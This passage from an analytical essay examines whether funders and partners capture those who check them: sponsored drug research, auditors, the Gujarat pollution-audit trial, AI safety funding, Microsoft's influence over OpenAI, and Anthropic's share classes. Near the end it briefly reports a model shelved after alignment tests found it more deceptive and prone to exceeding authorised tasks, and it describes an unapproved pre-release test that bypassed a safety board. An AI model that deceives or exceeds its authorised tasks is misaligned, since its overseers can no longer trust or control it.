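Companies have an innocent reason to report more successes, since they can abandon weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of those they expect to work. A fair comparison therefore has to cover the same drugs. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* examined papers that pool the results of earlier trials. Forty per cent of those with industry support recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22 per cent of the others, a gap that chance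 could explain. An earlier study by the same researchers compared papers closely matched for drug and disease and found a statistically significant difference. This makes the innocent explanation less likely, at least for reviews of trials.

The Cochrane review graded its evidence on results as moderate in quality and its evidence on conclusions as low, although Medical Xpress quotes Bero as calling the evidence "definitive". It is fair to say that sponsored medical research leans towards the sponsor, but the bias is modest compared with that in the tobacco reviews, and a reader usually can't detect it in any single trial.

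### Rating agencies and company auditors

Many firms must also pay someone to check them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited firm hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. A firm that dislikes a strict auditor can look for a more lenient one next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Auditors also have reasons to be strict, because their approval is worth little once people stop believing it, and investors who relied on a false report may sue them.

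Until the 1970s, investors paid for credit ratings, which assess how likely bond issuers are to repay their debts. Moody's began charging the issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality, where an agency had the most to gain from rating generously. Issuers may also have started giving the agency better information, but that would not obviously have raised ratings most where the fees were highest.

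Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of more recent ratings. Griffin and Tang examined one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that rated them for clients, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

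Auditors may also sell consulting and other services to the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and many people blamed the consulting fees for Andersen's failure to object to its accounts. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, tested whether such fees generally had this effect. They studied American companies in financial distress, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn investors that the company might not survive. Auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to give the warning, and the size of the audit fee made no difference either. The researchers suggested that the fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the value of keeping a client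 happy.

This is good evidence against the idea that every extra payment buys leniency. But auditors have most reason to be careful when deciding whether to warn that a company may not survive, because the decision is conspicuous and people will remember it if the company fails. In the same year, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson studied a less visible matter and found that companies buying more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits at or just above analysts' forecasts, a possible sign that managers had adjusted the figures. Later researchers disputed how robust the connection was. All these auditors depended on their clients for the audit fee itself, so comparing larger fees with smaller ones cannot show how auditors would behave if the client neither chose nor paid them.

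### The trial in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what happens in one industry when the interested party pays. Since 1996, the state has required plants that may pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and report to the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors could hardly have been taking all the measurements they reported.

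Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Plants in the new system could not choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid it 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. Technicians from engineering colleges then repeated a randomly chosen fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a few weeks.

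In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The researchers scored each reading with the formula

d = (a − b)/s

Here a is the auditor's reading, b is the technicians' reading of the same pollutant, and s is the standard deviation of the technicians' readings for that pollutant. A score of zero means the two readings matched. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Average pay stayed the same, but the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

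Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent technicians to some of the plants still audited under the old system. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful form of air pollution, but the technicians found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

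The auditors had invented many of their figures. The true readings did not cluster below the limit as the auditors' figures did. They would have clustered there if the cause had been innocent, with plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if industry had captured the regulator and obtained a limit that most plants could narrowly meet.

The new system removed most of the false reporting, as a comparison near the end of the second year shows.

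| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Technicians' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with technicians, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average gap between auditors' and technicians' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

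False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and over the two years the share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with the technicians' readings, the estimated effect was in the same direction but less precise, and it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

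About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the old one. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator punished plants explains this pattern well, because accurate reports put mainly the worst polluters at risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of those over readings below one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also account for part of the average difference. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although other records suggest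 that those plants really were that dirty.

The trial is the best evidence in this literature that the rules for choosing and paying a checker affect what the checker reports. It cannot show which rule caused the change, because all the treated plants were subject to all the rules at once. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, so the bonus probably helped. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an unmonitored auditor could have kept the extra money and kept inventing figures. Central payment without random assignment would have left plants free to shop for a lenient auditor.

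Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the technicians might have begun to collude with auditors if the trial had lasted longer. A second person can also check a pollution reading by repeating the measurement at the same pipe. There is no agreed instrument for measuring whether an AI model is safe, so a developer's lenient evaluator would be harder to catch.

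### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argue that technology companies' support for academic research resembles the tobacco industry's. They identify four things tobacco companies gained from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over the universities' decisions and over what individual scientists studied, and a supply of sympathetic experts. In 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Funders can also punish universities by withdrawing support, as Imperial Tobacco did with a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

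The Abdallas searched the public CVs and web pages of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received such money. Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 out of 33 (58 per cent) had received it. That count rose to 32 out of 33 when the Abdallas also included past jobs, internships and support during graduate study.

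The Abdallas could not determine how 16 other professors who had written on AI ethics were funded, so the true share could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of them had taken company money, to 71 per cent, if all had. Sampling four elite universities probably raises the figures, since companies concentrate their grants there.

The Abdallas also counted grants to professors working on AI of any kind, and 48 of the 83 with known funding, again 58 per cent, had received them. Companies were no more likely to have funded professors who wrote about ethics than AI researchers in general, as one would expect if they were mainly paying for useful technical work. A professor who depends on a company for a technical project may still hesitate to criticise it, but the finding does not support the idea that companies singled out their potential critics.

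Academics who read early drafts objected that peer review would protect research from its funders. The Abdallas replied that tobacco money distorted medicine and public health even though those fields have peer review. The comparison with drug trials strengthens their reply, since reviewers can check a study's methods much more easily than they can notice questions that nobody studied. Another objection to the tobacco comparison is that cigarettes kill people, whereas most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. The Abdallas accept this and admit they chose the comparison partly because it provokes a strong reaction. They also say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to manipulate academics, because no lawsuit has exposed those companies' files as lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' files.

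A larger gap in the evidence is that the Abdallas counted payments but did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors. Barnes and Bero made that comparison for passive smoking, and the Cochrane review did so for drugs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* therefore establishes a channel of influence, the third part of the five-part test for capture, but does not show whether the money changed anyone's research. Google itself treated funding alone as grounds for suspicion in 2017, when it questioned a campaign group's report on Google's academic grants because the group had taken money from Oracle, a competitor.

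### Who pays for outside checks on AI models

AI safety research has different funders from computer science as a whole. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, traces much of the money to the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the charitable vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. These figures are rough at best, because the article elsewhere gives the same $336 million as the organisation's total grants to all causes since 2011.

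No AI company controls this money, but Anthropic has close personal ties to the funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his job had affected any grant, but it objects that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. That concern is reasonable because so many of Anthropic's potential critics rely on this funder.

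Redwood Research, which tests methods for controlling AI systems, shows how much a small organisation can depend on a few donors. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and drew on savings to continue its work. Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about $25 million over the years, but the accounts don't show who stopped giving or why. A large grant may have ended. An organisation that can lose almost all its income in a year has to think about what its remaining donors want.

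SaferAI, which scores companies on how well they manage risk, has a more direct connection to one of them, Anthropic. According to the article, SaferAI's main funder is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and became an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the method behind the ratings. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the 12 companies it rates.

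Anthropic may deserve its high rank in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI publishes its method, and it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which a captured evaluator would have had little reason to do. The Gujarat researchers could identify dishonest auditors because technicians with no stake in the result measured the pollution again. SaferAI's ratings have had no similar check, so Anthropic's rank and lowered score don't show whether SaferAI's funding has influenced the ratings.

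Money from Anthropic itself may soon matter more. In January 2026 its seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which the article estimated could reach $37.8 billion, without naming the recipients. If even a small part goes to AI safety groups, organisations that evaluate Anthropic could come to rely on donors whose wealth depends on its share price. Grant applicants can guess which projects are likely to appeal to donors. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, described the field in 2026 as having "effectively one big funder" whom everyone must convince.

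METR, which tests advanced models before their release, has tried to avoid this problem by raising money from a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. But it still needs companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and it has acknowledged that no law obliges them to give outsiders the access safety testing requires. A developer that dislikes METR's findings could therefore refuse to let it test the next model. By contrast, a plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

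## Has Microsoft captured OpenAI?

Microsoft has influenced several of OpenAI's most important decisions, but the public evidence does not show that it has lastingly turned the company away from its stated purpose. The accusation of capture is strongest on the contract term that determines who may use OpenAI's technology if the company reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

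Much of the inside evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, claimed that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others had betrayed the nonprofit. He later added Microsoft as a defendant. By the time of the trial, he was accusing OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of aiding the breach, according to the technology news site GeekWire. He asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

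The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Because the claims failed on timing, the court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether Microsoft had helped. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* noted that Musk could still appeal.

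Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified for a defendant with a strong incentive to play down its power over OpenAI, and Musk owned a competitor. Emails and text messages from before the lawsuit are therefore better evidence than either man's testimony.

### From exclusive partner to one of several

Microsoft did not cause OpenAI's first move toward commerce, although that move made Microsoft's investment possible. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019, four months before Microsoft invested. Emails made public in the lawsuit show that the founders, including Musk, were discussing a for-profit arm in 2017.

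In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft (2019) described a partnership founded on "shared values of trustworthiness and empowerment". OpenAI (2019) was more practical, saying that its research needed a lot of capital for computing. It wrote that building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost but "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it planned to license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

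OpenAI began selling access to its models less than a year after Microsoft first invested, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The company changed its focus, and Microsoft was among those that profited. But no public document shows Microsoft asking for ChatGPT, which competes with Microsoft's own assistant. The cost of compute would also have pushed OpenAI to sell something whoever its backer was. This looks like mission drift rather than capture.

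Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Musk testified that the $10 billion convinced him OpenAI was straying from its mission. Microsoft expected a profit. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes a projection of a $92 billion return that was shown at the trial. That is about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had promised to invest in total.

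The 2023 deal kept Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as OpenAI's only cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to supply it. Two later agreements, which OpenAI summarised in public statements (OpenAI, 2025; OpenAI, 2026), made much larger changes.

| Term | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
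|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Microsoft is the exclusive provider | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud but ships them first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence | Some pre-AGI technology | Exclusive until AGI; covers models and products to 2032, even after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an expert panel | No change announced |
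| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | None announced | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Continue to 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's stake | $1 billion invested | About 27%, worth about $135 billion | Still a major shareholder |

The announcements don't give the percentage of revenue that OpenAI pays or the size of the cap. They do show that Microsoft gave up most of its power over where OpenAI's models run but held on to the technology.

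Amazon had a lot to do with the second of these changes. In February 2026 it said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which in turn planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. Amazon's cloud also became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. The previous summer, OpenAI had already agreed to use Google's cloud. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company's business. Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity.

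This is good evidence against the idea that Microsoft controls OpenAI's commercial decisions. OpenAI took money from Microsoft's largest cloud competitor on terms that Microsoft disliked but ultimately accepted. In return, Microsoft no longer has to share its own revenue with OpenAI, and its income from OpenAI no longer depends on when AGI arrives. However, a developer that can choose its cloud may still be unable to delay a launch, and the promise to ship first on Azure gives Microsoft a continuing interest in OpenAI's release dates.

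### How much each company needs the other

In April 2022, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he feared Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its personal computers in the 1980s, and its supplier later overtook it. Nadella explained the investment in court by saying that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reports. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it took scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". This was convenient testimony, but he had expressed the same worry in the email four years earlier.

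Microsoft's accounts show how large the dependence has become. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments. That is twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid into the company since 2019. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to about three months of that revenue. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft manager, had put total revenue from the relationship at roughly $9.5 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the $24.1 billion unless Wetter was describing an earlier period or a narrower kind of revenue.

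OpenAI probably provides most of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft said in spring 2026 that its AI business was bringing in more than $37 billion a year and had grown by 123 per cent. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) used these figures to estimate AI revenue for the fiscal year at about $34 billion, which would make OpenAI's share about 70 per cent. The estimate is rough, because it converts a growing annual rate into a yearly total and assumes that Microsoft counts all of OpenAI's payments as AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of the company's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox.

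OpenAI depends on Microsoft for computing. In 2025 it promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, equal to more than a third of Microsoft's entire backlog of undelivered commercial contracts in June 2026. Microsoft also owned about 25 per cent of OpenAI by then, a stake worth some $213 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. It accounts for this stake by the equity method, which American accounting rules generally reserve for investors with significant influence but not control. As in the bargaining model, Microsoft cannot easily threaten to cut off a customer when it owns so much of it.

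The balance of power between Microsoft and OpenAI has shifted over time. Nadella testified that other potential investors had turned OpenAI down in its early years, when Microsoft was giving it cheap computing and hoping for useful publicity. OpenAI had no comparable backer until well after ChatGPT succeeded. If Microsoft could ever dictate to OpenAI, it was probably before 2024, and two of the three episodes that critics cite most often come from that period.

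### An unapproved test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before their release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had accused Microsoft of bypassing the board. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, containing an unreleased version of GPT-4, without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used GPT-4. After looking into it again, the company confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model before the board had reviewed them. The board gave its approval afterwards.

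Microsoft started the test and had an obvious motive, since it was about to challenge Google in search. By Kokotajlo's account, once the safety board knew about the trial, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. OpenAI's directors learned of the test from an employee. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that Altman had just spent hours in a meeting with the directors without mentioning it. Microsoft may have been glad that he didn't tell them, but keeping the directors informed was Altman's job.

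Under the five-part test, the rule was specific enough to break, Microsoft had a reason to break it, and the licence provided a channel by giving Microsoft the model. The rule does not predate Microsoft's involvement, because it came out of the partnership, although OpenAI's 2018 charter had already committed the company to making AGI safe. The larger problem is that capture concerns a developer's decisions, and it was Microsoft that chose to test the model. An accusation of capture would have to be that OpenAI let the breach pass because it feared losing Microsoft as a partner.

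Microsoft's investment may have led OpenAI to overlook the small trial. The companies announced the $10 billion deal in January 2023 and were probably negotiating it around the time of the trial. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to overlook it. It was preparing to release ChatGPT to the public, and its leaders wanted people to use their models. Without the safety board's minutes or OpenAI's internal messages, outsiders can't tell which reason mattered, so the last part of the test for capture remains undecided.

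### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news minutes before the public did. Within five days Altman had his job back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, as Courthouse News notes.

According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that Microsoft had almost immediately begun a backup plan to move OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff into an organisation that Microsoft controlled. On the Monday he announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, and OpenAI's employees understood that there were jobs for them too. That day he also called for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya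 Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). He left open whether Microsoft would ask for seats on the board.

The most direct pressure on the directors came from OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, and the directors had told them very little. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive Capital, the investment firm leading that purchase, pressed for Altman's return, as did other investors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter. Altman bargained over who would sit on the new board.

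Nadella's testimony suggests that he was reacting to the staff at least as much as directing them. According to The American Bazaar, he said he had been "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", which would have been bad for both companies. He also complained that the directors had never explained themselves.

Microsoft's job offer made it practical for OpenAI's staff to resign en masse. Microsoft had a supercomputer and the right to use OpenAI's models, and a new company founded by the staff would have had neither. The directors knew that they might be left with no employees. Carpenter and Moss require only that an outside party caused an appreciable part of a change, and Microsoft's role in the staff's victory very probably meets that standard. The staff's wishes were just as necessary, because the offer would not have threatened the board if employees had wanted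 to stay.

In text messages from that month, Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott went further and discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board with Altman. GeekWire reports that Scott's response to one candidate was a "strong, strong no", and that an unredacted copy shown at the trial identifies her as Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. People Matters reports that Nadella attributed the objection to Microsoft's competition with Google. Greene did not join the board.

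These messages are the strongest evidence in the public record that Microsoft used its influence. In them, executives of a commercial partner discussed who should govern a charity and objected to one candidate, Greene, for a commercial reason. The messages do not prove that the objection kept her off the board. The departing directors had to agree to their successors, and they may never have considered her.

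It is also hard to say whether Altman's return took OpenAI away from its purpose. The company had given its directors the power to dismiss the chief executive so that investors could not overrule them. They used that power and lost, which shows the safeguard was weak against a partner and staff acting together. But the directors never showed publicly that keeping Altman would endanger the mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not prompted it and that Altman's conduct had not required it. The new directors owed their seats to the outcome and published only a summary, so the review deserves limited weight. Still, critics need evidence that a different chief executive would have served the mission better, and they have not produced it.

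Microsoft gained little formal power from the crisis. It got only an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company intent on running OpenAI might have held out for more, although this scrutiny gave Microsoft a good reason not to.

### The restructuring and the meaning of AGI

OpenAI's leaders wanted to replace capped returns with ordinary shares. Investors pressed for this too, but the evidence mainly concerns investors other than Microsoft. According to press reports at the time, those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank could sharply reduce its 2025 investment if the restructuring had not happened by the end of that year.

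Microsoft had power because OpenAI needed its agreement to restructure. The negotiations were hostile enough that OpenAI's executives discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive conduct, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025. When the two companies reached a deal that October, OpenAI listed Microsoft's support for the new structure first among the terms. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had meanwhile obtained their own conditions, and the nonprofit kept formal control.

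Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft appeared to have extracted "significant concessions". The most important concerned AGI. Until then, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not extend beyond that point. This reserved the most powerful systems for a body with a declared duty to humanity, but left Microsoft exposed to a decision it could not control. Under the new terms, a panel of experts set up jointly by the two companies must confirm any declaration, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

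The longer licence matters more than the panel. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, the present terms let Microsoft use it until 2032, whereas the 2019 terms would have given Microsoft no right to it. That use is subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that neither company has publicly described. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner, when the panel confirms AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. But the agreement does not count model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running the model as research, so Microsoft keeps what it would need to operate the system.

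The extension of Microsoft's licence comes closer to passing the five-part test than any other part of the relationship. OpenAI's charter promised in 2018, before Microsoft invested, to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Microsoft wanted continued access to a technology that the original licence had excluded. Its power to withhold agreement gave it a channel of influence, and the terms then moved in its favour. Neither OpenAI's competitors nor SoftBank had an interest in extending Microsoft's licence to 2032. OpenAI's need for capital explains why it was willing to make a concession, but only Microsoft's wishes explain why that concession was a longer licence.

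The case for capture is weakest on whether the change harms OpenAI's purpose. The old clause gave the board a financial reason to declare AGI too early, because doing so would have freed OpenAI from sharing its best technology with its largest investor. Outside experts would be less tempted. The clause may also have protected less than it seemed to. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed a year earlier to define AGI as technology able to generate about $100 billion in profits, a threshold with no obvious connection to the benefit of humanity. And giving one more company access to AGI could leave power less concentrated than if OpenAI had it alone. Whether the change looks like a serious loss or an improvement depends on how much one trusts OpenAI's board, and the charter is too vague to settle the question.

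A less noticed term of the October agreement lets OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they meet certain capability criteria. The term widened OpenAI's options, but it also shows that the contract governed whether OpenAI could give a model away, a decision that a developer with a duty to humanity might be expected to make alone.

The April 2026 agreement removed the remaining financial reason to declare AGI early, since OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its longer licence. How much OpenAI conceded by granting that licence will depend on how Microsoft uses it if OpenAI reaches AGI before the end of 2032.

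### Open rivalry and a shelved model

Since October 2025 Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it builds on OpenAI's technology before anyone declares AGI, its agreement with OpenAI limits how much computing power it may use, although the limits far exceed the scale of the largest systems of that time. In June 2026 Microsoft released seven models of its own, for tasks including coding, image editing and speech. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, described this as freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and Mistral, and it gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic shares in one quarter.

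Because the two companies are rivals, they are less likely to have come to share one outlook, as cultural capture would require. Microsoft could still put pressure on OpenAI, because its threats become more believable as its own models improve. For now, however, the revenue Microsoft gets from OpenAI makes those threats much less believable.

The best recent evidence about OpenAI's own priorities is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. The model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes this explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had been more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Microsoft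 stood to gain from a successful launch as a shareholder and a seller of OpenAI's models, as did OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic and Google for customers.

The decision is hard to reconcile with strong capture, in which OpenAI's commitments would no longer restrain it. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's influence in particular. Nobody has reported that Microsoft wanted the model released or was consulted, and a cloud provider has reasons of its own not to sell business customers a model that deceives them. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder case would be one in which Microsoft needed the revenue that quarter and the model was safe enough to sell without embarrassment but had not completed the tests OpenAI had promised.

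## How much influence do Amazon and Google have over Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but have almost no formal power over it. They also supply much of its computing, sell its models to their customers and compete with it. No public evidence shows that either company has used this position to change any of Anthropic's safety decisions, though Anthropic's filings help explain how a partner could.

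The main source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October and amended in November, shortly before its shares began trading. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, so Anthropic had good reason to be frank about its partners. The threat of lawsuits also leads lawyers to list dangers that may never arise, so a warning in a prospectus isn't evidence that the harm has happened.

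### Five classes of share

Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes, which separate a share in the profits from a say in running the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and founders for part of their wealth | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
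| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General votes cover almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. If the board proposed a merger and every Class A shareholder voted against it, the founders' single Class F share would still be enough to pass it, by 50.1% to 49.9%.

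Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. A majority of the public vote would then decide. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

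Amazon and Google hold Class N shares. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 per cent, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A Class N share generally becomes a voting share only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can't gain votes by converting its own shares. The law does give partners a vote in a few cases. In Delaware, for example, a class of shareholders can usually vote on a charter amendment that would single out its shares for worse treatment. This protects their investment but gives them no say over models or safety.

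Amazon could raise its stake in Anthropic from 14.6 per cent to 23.6 per cent by converting all the notes through which it has lent the company money into shares. The agreements limit Amazon's ownership to 12 per cent and Google's to 14.99 per cent, but each investor can waive its own limit, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Limits that the investors can waive do little to protect Anthropic. Amazon's present stake is already above its limit, possibly because the two figures count shares differently. Its holding is nearer 11 per cent when measured against Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, which seems to include shares the company has yet to issue.

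### Who can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power over the board does not expire. In October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one vacant seat. Its chair was Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

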